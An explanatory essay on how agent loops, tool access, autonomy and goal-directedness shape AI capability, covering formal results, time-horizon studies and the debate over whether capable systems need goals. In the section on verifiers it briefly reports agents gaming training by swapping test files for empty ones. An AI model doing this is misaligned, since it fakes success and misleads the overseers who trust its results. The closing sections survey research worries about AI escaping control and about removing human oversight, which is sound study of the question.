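# How agency, goal-directedness and tool use contribute to what AI systems can do

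## Agents, tools, goals and capability: the basic ideas

An AI agent is an AI model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, sees the result, and chooses again until it stops or is stopped. Most current agents use a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, and act through software tools such as a search engine, a code interpreter or a computer's file system. People use them to write and repair programs, research questions on the web and operate desktop software. An agent can finish jobs that the same model cannot finish in a single reply, so a claim about what "AI can do" often depends on whether the model was tested as an agent or on a single reply.

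Researchers have never agreed on what counts as an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two company definitions. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic requires that the model direct its own process and tool use. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) collects seven more definitions, the oldest from a 1995 textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. That definition covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which includes a motion-sensitive light switch. The loop is a more practical test because anyone can check whether a system has one.

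### From one reply to a loop

A language model takes in text and generates more text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an account of OpenAI's coding agent, describes the steps. Software converts the user's prompt into tokens, which are integers that represent entries in the model's vocabulary. The model generates new tokens one at a time, each depending on all the tokens before it, and the software converts them back into words. The model may reason at length in its reply, but while it does, it receives no information beyond what it learned in training and what the prompt contains.

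In the 2026 lecture *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today's Agents*, Lambert gives two requests that show the limits of a model that can only produce text. If a user asks who the president is, the answer is only as current as the training data. If a user asks the model to move some papers out of a downloads folder and rename them by date, the user gets nothing useful, because producing text doesn't move or rename files.

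A tool call closes both gaps. The prompt lists the available tools and the format for requesting them. When the model outputs a request in that format, with the tool's name and inputs, ordinary software outside the model reads the request, runs the tool and adds the result to the text. The model then continues from there. Lambert's example is printing pi to 50 digits. The model writes a short program instead of reciting the digits from memory, an interpreter runs it, and the output appears partway through the reply. The interpreter does the exact arithmetic, but the model still has to know a suitable algorithm and code it correctly.

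In a loop, the software returns to the model after every result and lets it choose the next step. Lambert implements this in about a dozen lines of code, which send the conversation to the model, hand the reply to the user if it contains no tool call, and otherwise run the calls, append the results and start again. GitHub, the code-hosting company, describes its own version as "purely mechanical", with the model deciding when to stop. A fixed script can also call ten tools in a row, but an agent can choose each call based on what the previous one returned.

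In this arrangement, memory mostly consists of re-sending earlier text to the model. In Codex, the OpenAI agent that Bolin describes, every request to the model includes the whole conversation so far, with earlier tool calls and their results. The text keeps growing, and an agent that makes hundreds of calls can fill the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens for one call. Codex then replaces the history with a shorter version. Anthropic's software for its Claude agents similarly summarizes the history. Anthropic warns that the summary may omit instructions from early in the conversation, so it advises developers to keep lasting rules in a file that the software adds to every request.

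The loop also needs a stopping rule. Usually it ends when the model replies without calling a tool, which shows that the model has stopped but not that the task is done. GitHub's software sends one signal whenever the loop ends and another only if the model explicitly marks the task complete. Developers can also set limits, such as a maximum number of turns or a spending cap.

All this surrounding software is called the harness, or "scaffold" in many papers. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, treats an agent as a model plus a harness. It lists six jobs for the harness: presenting observations, managing context, running the control loop, carrying out actions, storing state, and checking and governing what happens.

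### One bug in three set-ups

Suppose a program fails some of its automatic tests because of a fault in the code. In the simplest set-up, the user pastes the faulty file into a chat and asks for a correction. The model reads the code, infers what is probably wrong and writes a new version, which may well be right. But it sees the test file and error messages only if the user pastes those too, and it cannot check whether its correction works. The user has to run the tests and, if they fail, paste the output back into the chat, which are steps a harness would carry out automatically.

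Suppose the model now has a code interpreter but can call it only once per reply. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) imposed this restriction to keep its model from calling tools endlessly without answering. With the broken program, the model can use its one call to run the tests and see what fails, or to try out a proposed fix. A single script might attempt both, but the model has to write all of it before seeing any output. If the output is unexpected, the model can revise its answer once but cannot test the revision.

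Anthropic's documentation traces the full loop for the request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". In the first turn the model runs the tests, and three fail. In the second it opens the faulty file and the test file. In the third it edits the code and runs the tests again, and all three pass. The fourth turn is a short message to the user, and the run ends because that message contains no tool call. A cap of two turns would have ended the run before the edit.

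The loop gave the model the actual failures, a file the user never pasted, and a check on the finished work. Here the test suite is a verifier, which is anything an agent or a grader can use to check whether a result is right. A verifier can also give the wrong result. Lambert reports that some agents, during training on command-line tasks, passed the tests by replacing the test files with ones that did nothing.

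### Tool access, autonomy, goal-directedness and capability

Writers often run these four together under the word "agentic". They are different things, and each can change while the others stay put.

Tool access is the set of tools that a system can call. Schick and colleagues tested one model with and without tool calls. On ASDiv, a set of arithmetic word problems, it scored 14.8 without them and 40.4 with them, mostly because it could use a calculator. They also gave much smaller models a question-answering system, a calculator and a Wikipedia search engine. The smallest scored about the same with the tools as without them, apart from some benefit from the search engine. Tool access therefore increases capability only if the model can tell when to use a tool and what to do with the answer.

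Autonomy is how far a system works without a person doing some of the work, correcting it or approving its actions. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that an agent's autonomy is a design choice made by its developers. They illustrate this with one agent at five levels of autonomy, keeping the model, tools, computer and request (a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States) the same. At the lowest level, the user does the planning and the agent suggests search terms. In the middle, the agent plans and works while the user comments, and at the top the user only observes. Having many tools does not in itself make an agent autonomous. In their example, an agent with only a calculator runs all day unsupervised, while a well-equipped one keeps asking its user for feedback.

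Some authors instead treat autonomy as a capacity. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, count it among seven capacities that make up agency and define it as the capacity to exercise the other six without outside control. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) proposes two scales, one for what an agent can do and one for how much freedom an organisation allows it. The first informs the second but doesn't determine it. It is clearer to use "autonomy" only for the freedom an agent is allowed, and to count the ability to work unaided as capability. An agent that could finish a job alone but must ask before every step is then very capable but has little autonomy.

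Goal-directedness concerns whether a system uses the abilities it has. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) asked models to estimate the height of a block from noisy measurements, which they could repeat as often as they liked. Most did reasonably well when this was the only task. The same models did much worse when measuring was the first step towards building the tallest possible tower, often because they took too few measurements. The measuring action was the same and nobody intervened in either case, so the models were making less use of a skill they had already shown. The tests date from March and April 2025, and several of the models were from 2024. A low score on the tower task alone would not have shown that the models were underusing a skill, because, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness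 in Language Model Agents* (2026) cautions, consistent failure may reflect a lack of ability. Formal measures are meant to separate a lack of ability from a lack of goal-directedness by testing each sub-skill alone.

Capability here means what a system can accomplish under stated conditions, though researchers dispute how much of the system's surroundings those conditions should include. In the block task, two agents can differ only in capability. Both might have the same measuring action, work unsupervised and measure as carefully as they can, but one builds a taller tower because it is better at combining noisy readings. Both can still be fully goal-directed, because Everitt and colleagues' definition compares each agent with the best it could have done with its own skills.

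In practice, the four affect one another. The calculator raised the larger model's score on arithmetic, and a person who approves each step may catch an error or delay a job that was going well. If a trial changes two of them at once, such as by adding tools and removing supervision, its result can't be attributed to either change alone.

### A short history of tool-using models

The basic pattern dates from the early 2020s. In *WebGPT* (December 2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer questions with a text-only web browser, using about 6,000 human demonstrations. The model's only memory between steps was a written summary, and browsing ended when the model issued a stop command, used up its actions or collected the maximum length of quotations. In *ReAct* (October 2022), Yao, Zhao and colleagues prompted a model to alternate written reasoning with actions and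 the resulting observations. Compared with reasoning alone, looking things up raised accuracy in checking factual claims from 56.3% to 60.9%, but slightly lowered the score on HotpotQA, whose questions draw on several Wikipedia passages, from 29.4% to 27.4%. Later tests in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) cast doubt on whether alternating reasoning and action explained the gains at all. Toolformer followed in February 2023 and needed only a handful of human-written examples for each tool. The model inserted trial tool calls into ordinary text, and the researchers kept those whose results made the following words easier to predict. Developers then turned to reinforcement learning, in which a system tries sequences of steps on many tasks and learns from those that succeed (Varoquaux, *AI agents that use tools*, 2025). OpenAI (2025) trained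 its o3 and o4-mini models this way to judge when to use a tool as well as how.

That last change matters when working out where an agent's capability comes from. In the ReAct experiments, the looping behaviour came from the prompt, whereas current training builds much of it into the model's weights. Lambert's example is Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, which took more steps per task as its developers used more computation for reinforcement learning. In its training environments, a single attempt could involve thousands of tool calls.

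By late 2026, agents are ordinary working tools, especially in software engineering, where one request can lead an agent to read files, edit them and run tests over many steps. Other agents compile research reports or operate a computer through its screen. Some harnesses start additional agents to work on parts of a job in parallel. Many of the hardest tests of agents now set a whole task in a working computer system and check the state of the system afterwards.

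### Comparing agents with people

People do not work from memory alone either. Yao and colleagues describe a cook who opens a recipe book, checks the fridge and uses soy sauce when there is no salt. Chai and Railton note that people solve problems by acting, individually or collectively. An office worker has notes, a search engine and colleagues. Comparing an AI with an individual human therefore means little unless we specify which person, what tools and help they have, how much time they get, and how familiar they already are with the work.

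WebGPT shows how much the terms of a comparison can affect its result. Human judges preferred the best version's answers to those of people using the same browser 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted answers on the forum Reddit 69% of the time. Nakano and colleagues considered the first comparison more meaningful, partly because both sides followed the same instructions and gave references. But each of the model's answers was selected from 64 attempts, an advantage the people did not have. Access to tools can also make a comparison uneven. o4-mini scored 99.5% on AIME 2025, an American school mathematics competition, when it could run Python code. OpenAI warned against comparing that score with those of models without tools, because a computer makes the exam easier. The same warning applies to comparisons with students working on paper.

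### Where the credit belongs

It is also hard to tell how much of an agent's success comes from the model and how much from what surrounds it. Lambert cites an experiment by the chip company Nvidia on SWE-bench Verified, a test that asks agents to repair real software faults. With the same weights, one model solved 3.8% of the tasks inside OpenAI's Codex harness and 34.6% inside another harness, Qwen Code. Reinforcement learning inside the Codex harness then raised the 3.8% to 26.4%, while the same training inside Qwen Code, which the model already handled fluently, added less than one point. Much of the original gap therefore came from the model's unfamiliarity with the Codex harness, which training could remove. Guo and colleagues ask whether the bottleneck in agent performance lies in the model, the harness or the coupling between them.

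## Formal results on tools, error correction and long tasks

A proof can compare two systems that run the same model and differ in only one respect, such as whether they can call a tool. Experiments seldom isolate a single difference like this, because developers often retrain a model or rewrite its harness when they add a tool. But proofs rely on assumptions, some of which hold only approximately for real agents.

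### What a tool adds to written reasoning

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, prove two theorems about what a code interpreter adds to a language model. Wu and colleagues had argued that reinforcement learning can make a text-only model's existing solutions more likely but cannot produce solutions that initially had zero probability. Lin and Xu aim to show that a tool removes this limit. Because almost any string of text has some tiny probability, their first theorem counts only outputs whose probability is at least a threshold, ε.

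The proof uses a random oracle, an imaginary black box from cryptography that returns a random string of m bits for each new input and the same string if that input is repeated. Suppose the solution to a problem includes the oracle's output. A model with access to the oracle gets the string in one call, while a text-only model has to guess it and is right with probability 2^−m, about one in a million for 20 bits. The rest of the solution is the same for both models, so the text-only model's chance of producing the whole solution is the other model's chance multiplied by 2^−m. With enough bits, the text-only model's chance falls below ε while the chance for the model with oracle access stays above it.

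The oracle stands for information the model doesn't have. Lin and Xu extend the argument informally to web search, where a model without the search engine would have to guess a page's contents. The proof does not cover ordinary calculation, because a text-only model could in principle work through a real hash function in writing, one operation at a time.

Lin and Xu's second theorem does cover calculation, and it depends on the token limit. For example, a program can check every whole number up to ten million with a loop of a few dozen tokens. Writing out the same search in prose takes at least one token per number, and Lin and Xu's experiments capped each response at 16,384 tokens. Under any limit, some problems are too large to work through in prose but can still be solved by a program that fits. Similar arguments apply to files, which let an agent store more than its context window can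 hold, and to proof checkers and test suites, which can rule out a wrong approach using only a few tokens.

This second proof compares two ways of carrying out the same algorithm, so it doesn't show that a text-only model can't solve the problem. A program can add up the numbers from one to ten million by looping through them, but a model that knows the formula n(n + 1)/2 can do it in a line. The proof also assumes that the model writes a correct program, and it counts tokens but not the interpreter's running time. The data must also already be stored outside the prompt. One of Lin and Xu's examples is a system of 1,000 equations in 1,000 unknowns, which has a million coefficients. Typing them into the program would cancel the saving in tokens.

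The first proof also has a gap. Lin and Xu argue that a model loses nothing by gaining a tool, since it can always decline to use it. That shows that every text-only solution keeps some probability, but the probability could still drop below ε. Lin and Xu also gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 256 attempts at each of 512 hard olympiad problems, with and without an interpreter. It solved 15.4% of the problems only with the interpreter and 1.8% only without it. That 1.8% is about nine problems, few enough that chance may explain them. The interpreter version had also received extra training, so the 15.4% doesn't measure the effect of the tool alone.

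### Looking facts up instead of memorising them

A model can also use a tool to retrieve facts that it would otherwise have to store in its weights. *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues, 2025) shows by a counting argument that a model's size strictly limits how many facts it can store in its weights. A model with P parameters of b bits each has at most 2^(bP) possible settings, and each setting gives one fixed set of answers. A type of model that can memorise any possible database therefore needs at least as many settings as there are possible databases.

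The experiments use invented biographies. Each person has a birthplace (7 possible values), a birth date (16,800), an address (213) and an occupation (100). Specifying one person takes log₂ 7 + log₂ 16,800 + log₂ 213 + log₂ 100 bits, or about 31. Language models in practice store around 2 bits per parameter, so each person takes about 16 parameters. The number of parameters needed grows in proportion to the number of people, so a million people need about 16 million.

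A model that looks facts up avoids this. Houliston and colleagues construct a transformer, the standard type of neural network behind language models, with at most eight blocks of layers. Its size depends on the number of attributes but not on the number of people. When a user asks where Thierry de Sienne was born, the network identifies the attribute as birthplace, writes a database query for it and copies the name into the query. The database returns "Germany", and the network copies that into its answer. The copying works for any name, so the same network can serve a database of any size.

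In their tests on small models trained from scratch, each additional fact to memorise required about eight more parameters. Models that could look facts up in a database needed no further parameters after about 1,000 facts. Below that number, they tended to memorise the answers despite having the database, and they did badly on new databases. They learned a general lookup rule only when trained on enough facts. With larger, already trained models, memorising up to 50,000 facts lowered scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible sentence endings, especially for the smaller of these models. Learning to look the facts up left those scores almost unchanged.

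The memory limit assumes that the facts are unrelated. If family members share an address, the model can store the pattern and needs fewer parameters. The limit is also loose for large models, since by the same arithmetic a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 500 million of these biographies if it stored nothing else. The lookup result assumes a correct database and a question that matches a single entry, and it doesn't guarantee that training will find the network. *T1* (2025) contains a related theorem that a model checking sums doesn't need to memorise a table of additions if it has a checking tool.

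### How errors build up over many steps

All of these results need only a single tool call. On longer tasks, small error rates compound. If each step succeeds with probability p and any uncorrected error ruins the task, n steps succeed with probability p^n. At 99% per step, the chance of success falls to 50% after about 69 steps (ln(0.5)/ln(0.99)) and to 37% after 100.

If the agent catches nine errors in ten, perhaps by running tests after each step, and redoes the faulty steps, only about one step in a thousand leaves a lasting error. The task length at which the agent has a 50% chance of success then rises to roughly 690 steps, or 687 if the repeated steps can fail too. The repairs add little work, since fewer than one step in a hundred needs repeating, but the checks may add much more.

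| Errors per step | Share caught and redone | Success over 100 steps | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 37% | 69 |
| 0.5% | none | 61% | 138 |
| 1% | half | 61% | 138 |
| 1% | nine in ten | 90% | about 690 |
| 1% | 99 in 100 | 99% | about 6,900 |

Catching half the errors has the same effect as halving the error rate. Adding a good verifier to the harness can therefore increase the length of tasks an agent completes as much as switching to a considerably better model would.

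The calculation makes errors look easier to correct than they are in some cases. It treats errors as independent, so a second try has the same 99% chance of success as the first, but an agent that lacks some piece of knowledge may make the same mistake again. It also assumes that the agent notices the error at once and can undo it. If the agent discovers only at step 60 that it made a wrong assumption at step 5, it may have to redo everything in between, and retrying cannot restore a file that the agent has deleted without a backup. However, the calculation also overstates the damage errors do, since many mistakes in real work do not harm the final result.

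Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that a rise in accuracy from 99% to 99.5% per step looks negligible on a test of short tasks, but doubles the length of task that an agent completes half the time. They also tested execution by itself, giving models the plan and the knowledge that a long task required so that failures could not come from bad planning or ignorance. The models still failed as simple tasks grew longer. Models were also more likely to make a mistake when their earlier mistakes were in the context, an effect the paper calls self-conditioning. The arithmetic above leaves this effect out, because it gives every step the same chance of success whatever came before. Larger models were no less prone to self-conditioning, but models that reasoned at length before answering were less prone to it.

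Self-conditioning is a reason for harness designers to be careful about what an agent's memory includes. A harness that re-sends the whole conversation, as Codex does, also re-sends the agent's earlier errors, which may make further errors more likely. But the agent needs some record of a failed attempt to avoid repeating it.

### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same arithmetic to real agents, using minutes of human work instead of steps. He used data from METR, a research organisation that tests agents on software tasks and rates each task by how long it takes a human expert. In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute. If h is the agent's 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the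 time, it completes a task of length t with probability 2^(−t/h). An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work therefore has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

In this model, an agent's horizon at one success rate determines its horizon at every other. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.322, times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon should be about a seventieth of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data, METR had measured 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord judged to be within the margin of error. People fit the model less well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which at a constant failure rate implies about 0.4% success at 12 hours, but they actually succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that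 the data mixed people of different ability.

Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger agent, provided a harder test of Ord's model in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR estimated its time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for a 50% success rate and 27 minutes for an 80% success rate. Ord's model predicts 93 minutes at 80%. The measured ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon was 0.09, compared with a predicted 0.32.

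Some of that gap comes from the way METR fits its curves. In a March 2026 note, METR explained that its standard curve is very sensitive to occasional failures on easy tasks, which tend to lower the 80% horizon and raise the 50% one. Until that month, a mistake in the fit had the same two effects on strong models' results. For recent models, reasonable alternative curves lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. If both maximum changes applied to Opus 4.5, its ratio would be about 0.29 and Ord's prediction would nearly hold. But the choice of curve mattered most for a later model, Opus 4.6, so it probably explains only part of the gap.

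Hamilton (2026) tried the more flexible Weibull distribution, in which the failure rate can change as a task goes on. Its shape parameter is 1 if the rate is constant and below 1 if the rate falls. Hamilton's estimates were below 1 for every AI model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. These results convinced Ord, who gave up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and concluded that agents become less likely to fail once they have survived the early part of a task. A value of 0.6 would put Opus 4.5's 80% horizon at about 44 minutes, which is closer to the measured 27 minutes than a constant rate would give.

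### Does the failure rate really fall during a task?

Another explanation, which Ord had raised in a footnote to his first paper, is that METR's tasks differ in difficulty even when they take people equally long. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of getting through each hour's worth of work, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. The agent succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks. Anyone who treated the tasks as alike would conclude that the risk of failure fell from 50% in the first hour to 18% in the second, even though each task's risk was the same in both hours.

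Real agents show this kind of split. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports how a GPT-5 agent did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to the agent's 50% horizon. The agent always solved about a third of these tasks, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that one cannot infer a falling failure rate from a horizon curve. If the 80% horizon on METR's standard curve is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less, the whole curve could have been produced by a mixture of tasks that each have their own constant failure rate, or by a mixture of tasks on which the rate rises. The ratio for Opus 4.5 is 0.09, so its results are compatible with a constant rate within each task, as long as the rate differs between tasks.

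Repeated runs of the same task provide more information. In the example above, an agent that attempts a one-hour task twice has a 41% chance of succeeding both times, the same as its chance of completing a single two-hour task. These match because the failure rate is constant throughout each task. If the rate fell during a task, the agent would be more likely to succeed at the two-hour run than at both one-hour runs, and if the rate rose, it would be less likely.

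Zhao made this comparison with METR's data and found no model whose results clearly favoured a falling failure rate. For the five strongest models in METR's original data, the results favoured a rising rate. In a newer dataset, whether they did depended on the source of the human completion times. When Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with real people, none of the ten leading models showed a clear rise. The method also assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is like a one-hour task. If longer tasks are harder for agents minute for minute, the method could show a rising failure rate even when the rate doesn't rise during a task. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to run agents on the same task at several lengths.

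Ord's single half-life does not describe a varied set of tasks well. Each task could still have a constant failure rate, though, and his later evidence for a falling rate is weak. The uncertainty is largest where people need the most reliability. Ord notes that the Weibull curve and METR's standard curve fit the data about equally well, but the Weibull curve's estimate of the task length at which AI systems succeed 99% of the time is one-twentieth as long. Calculating how errors compound shows how much error correction can help, but it is a poor guide to how long a task someone can safely hand over.

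### What competent agents must know about their environment

An agent that pursues a distant goal has to choose actions by their likely consequences. *General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) proves a formal version of this claim. The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, in which each action has fixed odds of leading to each next state. It also assumes that the agent's chance of success is within a set margin of the best possible for every goal in a large family, including sequences of up to n sub-goals, with n greater than one. Under these conditions, an observer can work out the odds of each action's results from the agent's choices alone, to within a bounded error.

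The method resembles offering someone a series of bets. Suppose a robot's push opens a stiff door 70% of the time. For different values of k, the observer lets the robot choose between two goals. It can press a red button and then open the door at most k times in ten pushes, or press a blue button and then open it more than k times. A competent robot picks the goal that is more likely to succeed. It presses blue when k is 6 or less and red when k is 7 or more, so the observer can estimate that a push opens the door around 70% of the time. For each k, the observer only needs to see which button the robot presses first, before it touches the door. Longer goals and a smaller margin of failure make the estimate more accurate, and the observer can repeat the procedure for every state and action.

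The agent "contains" a world model in the sense that its behaviour holds enough information to reconstruct one. The theorem does not specify how the agent stores that information. The agent might run an internal simulation before acting, or it might have a vast set of learned responses that never represent the door's odds as a number. The theorem also does not address whether a capable agent must have goals of its own, because in the theorem the user supplies the goals.

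Language models do not clearly meet the result's conditions. A coding agent cannot fully observe a person's intentions or a remote server's behaviour, and an agent that does well on one group of goals may fail badly on another. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that general agents cannot handle all tasks equally well, so it restates the result for one transition at a time, using goals whose best possible success rate depends on that transition alone. A language model could then have an accurate model of the parts of an environment where it performs reliably and a poor one elsewhere. For instance, a model that writes dependable database queries might contain good information about what the queries do but little about how the company uses the results.

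The reverse does not follow either, because an agent can know its environment well and still act badly in it, much as the models in Everitt and colleagues' block-stacking tests underused a skill they had. An agent in a loop can also make up for knowledge it lacks at the start. The robot has to choose a button before it has tried the door, whereas a coding agent in an unfamiliar project can run the tests before deciding what to do.

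## The argument over whether high capability requires goals

In the theorem on world models, the user chooses the goal. Since at least 2012, writers on AI have disagreed about whether a very capable system must also pursue outcomes, or whether people could get most of the same ability from a system that only answers questions. Most of these writers worry that AI systems will escape human control. Some hope that a system without goals would be safer, and others doubt it. Their claims about capability can be judged separately from that worry.

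### Advice without action

*Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) criticised the institute, which researched AI risk, for neglecting the difference between "tool" and "agent" AI. In Karnofsky's account, both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a set of data. A tool then shows the user that action, with its likely consequences and the alternatives, while an agent carries it out. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The user can follow the route, change the settings or ignore it. IBM's Watson could act as an agent by playing the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, or as a tool by listing its top candidate answers with a score for each.

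If all the intelligence lies in the calculation, developers can have a system display its results instead of acting on them without making it less intelligent. Karnofsky concluded that this kind of tool should be the default picture of how general AI would work.

The boundary between tools and agents may be hard to maintain in practice. *Tools want to become agents* describes a user who asks a tool for the best plan that the user's resources allow. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be the most effective of them, so the best plan may be to let the tool run the project. The user can refuse, but would then have to accept a worse plan.

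### Choosing what to learn and compute

Karnofsky's definition takes the data as given. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a 2016 essay with later additions, Gwern Branwen argues that a system that can choose its own data, computations and experiments will become more intelligent than one that cannot.

Choosing which data to collect can greatly reduce how much a system needs. Suppose a system must find the dose, on a scale from 0 to 1, at which a substance becomes toxic, to within a thousandth. If the doses are chosen at random, it needs roughly a thousand results. If it can pick each dose after seeing the last result, it can halve the remaining interval every time and needs about ten. In general, for a permitted error of ε, the number of results needed falls from order 1/ε to order log(1/ε). The Go program AlphaGo had a similar advantage. Learning to predict human moves brought it to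 professional level, and playing against itself then made it superhuman, because it could explore positions that never appeared in the human games.

Branwen also offers a "trivial proof" that agents are at least as good as tools, since an agent can always choose to just answer. As with Lin and Xu's similar argument about code interpreters, this option helps only a system that has learned when to use it. Branwen grants that learning this requires enough data, and that training an agent can require much more computation.

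The essay's economic argument for autonomy is that human oversight slows a system down and can also lower the quality of its decisions. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each financial trade, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the speed. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, the human partners at first chose most of the moves. By around 2007, according to Branwen, human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided the games.

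These examples make a better case for adaptive choice than for goals. A few lines of code can run the dose search and stop when they find the threshold. Branwen also counts "attention", by which a neural network gives more weight to some parts of its input, as an action. On that definition, a language model that has only learned to predict text is an agent, so the claim that capability needs agency no longer implies much about goals. Such models also got most of their general knowledge from text they did not choose.

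### Why long tasks might need goals

Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, connects capability with goals more directly. By "wanting" he means only a pattern of behaviour, in which a system brings about an outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might reasonably start talking about its goals, whatever was going on inside it. A strong chess program wants checkmate in this sense, because it gets there however its opponent plays.

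Long real-world projects repeatedly run into surprises, and a system that changed its target after each one would seldom finish anything. Soares therefore treats succeeding at long tasks and wanting things as more or less the same, and says the point seems almost tautological to him. If he is right, the interesting question is what else comes with this kind of wanting.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) is more cautious. He defines agentic planning as making and executing plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world. He expects it to be especially useful in complex, unfamiliar settings that allow little trial and error, such as selling a new product or running a scientific experiment. Even a system that only makes predictions might benefit, since it has to decide which data to gather and which lines of reasoning to follow. But he warns that people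 have a poor record of inferring what AI needs from how humans do a task. For example, he considers it unclear whether AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft well, plans at all, though one might have expected the game to require high-level planning.

Together, these writings suggest an argument with three premises:

1. Hard tasks need adaptive search, in which each step depends on the results of earlier ones.
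2. Adaptive search needs something that keeps steering towards one outcome.
3. Training a system to achieve outcomes makes it steer in this way generally, including outside the tasks it trained on.

### Do hard tasks need adaptive search?

Some difficult tasks seem not to require goals. Carlsmith mentions translating languages and classifying proteins, at least at the level AI had reached when he wrote. In 2026 a model also produced new mathematical results, mostly from single prompts. A defender of the premise can answer that a model reasoning at length may search within its reply, trying one approach, finding a contradiction and trying another. If so, the premise holds for mathematics, but adaptive search doesn't always require tools or actions in the world.

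*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) offers preliminary evidence about software work. Agents' scores on a simple test of adaptability, based on developmental psychology, correlated at r = 0.95 with their scores on the software-repair test SWE-bench. But stronger models tend to do better on most tests, so the correlation doesn't show that adaptability causes the better repairs.

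The premise is most likely to hold when the necessary information doesn't exist until somebody acts, such as when an agent has to find out how an unfamiliar server responds to a request.

### Does the search need a single goal-seeker?

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expects AI to become able to do almost any task, but rejects the assumption that one goal-seeking agent must do them all. His alternative, "Comprehensive AI Services", is a large collection of systems that each deliver a bounded result with bounded time and resources. One of the services is developing new services, so the collection can keep expanding the range of tasks it can do.

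Drexler's main example is AI research, which includes designing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for better network architectures and designing chips. These jobs are loosely connected, and none of them requires a system that can do everything. Such research might produce a general-purpose agent, but he sees no need for one to carry it out. He also separates learning from competence. A released AI system can be fixed software that works well without learning further, while its developers pool the experience of many copies to train a successor. Progress therefore doesn't depend on an agent that keeps improving itself.

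Carlsmith describes how separate systems might together do the strategic planning of a company's chief executive. One system generates plans, a second predicts their effect on long-term earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks the chosen plan into smaller tasks. None of these systems needs to have the goal of raising earnings. Carlsmith still counts the combination as an agentic planner, because its designers built it to choose and carry out plans to raise earnings.

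The example shows that a system can be capable without a goal inside any one model, as long as people, or the software that passes work between the models, keep the project on course. A goal written into that software is text or code that a developer can read and change, whereas a goal that a model acquired in training is much harder to find. A person can also keep the project on course by telling a chatbot about each setback and acting on its next suggestion. That takes time, and Carlsmith expects efficiency to favour removing people as AI systems become faster.

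Drexler expected substantially distinct systems to handle language translation, theorem proving and aircraft design, but a single language model can now do a wide range of such jobs. His more general point still holds, because a model with broad abilities can work on one narrow task at a time.

### A scientist without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) share many of Soares's fears about agents but deny that high intelligence requires agency. They describe three "pillars" of agency: intelligence, affordances (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would keep the intelligence, restrict the actions to answering questions, and have no goals.

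In their sense, a system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A classifier that learns to report accurate probabilities has no such preference, but it would have one if its developers made it give one category twice as much weight as another.

The Scientist AI has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data and gives more weight to those that are simple and fit well. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions:

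P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(T | D) × P(Y | X, T)

Here D is the data, X is the question, Y is a possible answer, and the sum runs over the theories T. Each question has one correct probability according to the world model, so a perfectly trained system could not pick an answer for its effect on the world. A real neural network would only approximate that probability, though Bengio and colleagues expect the approximation to improve with more computing power.

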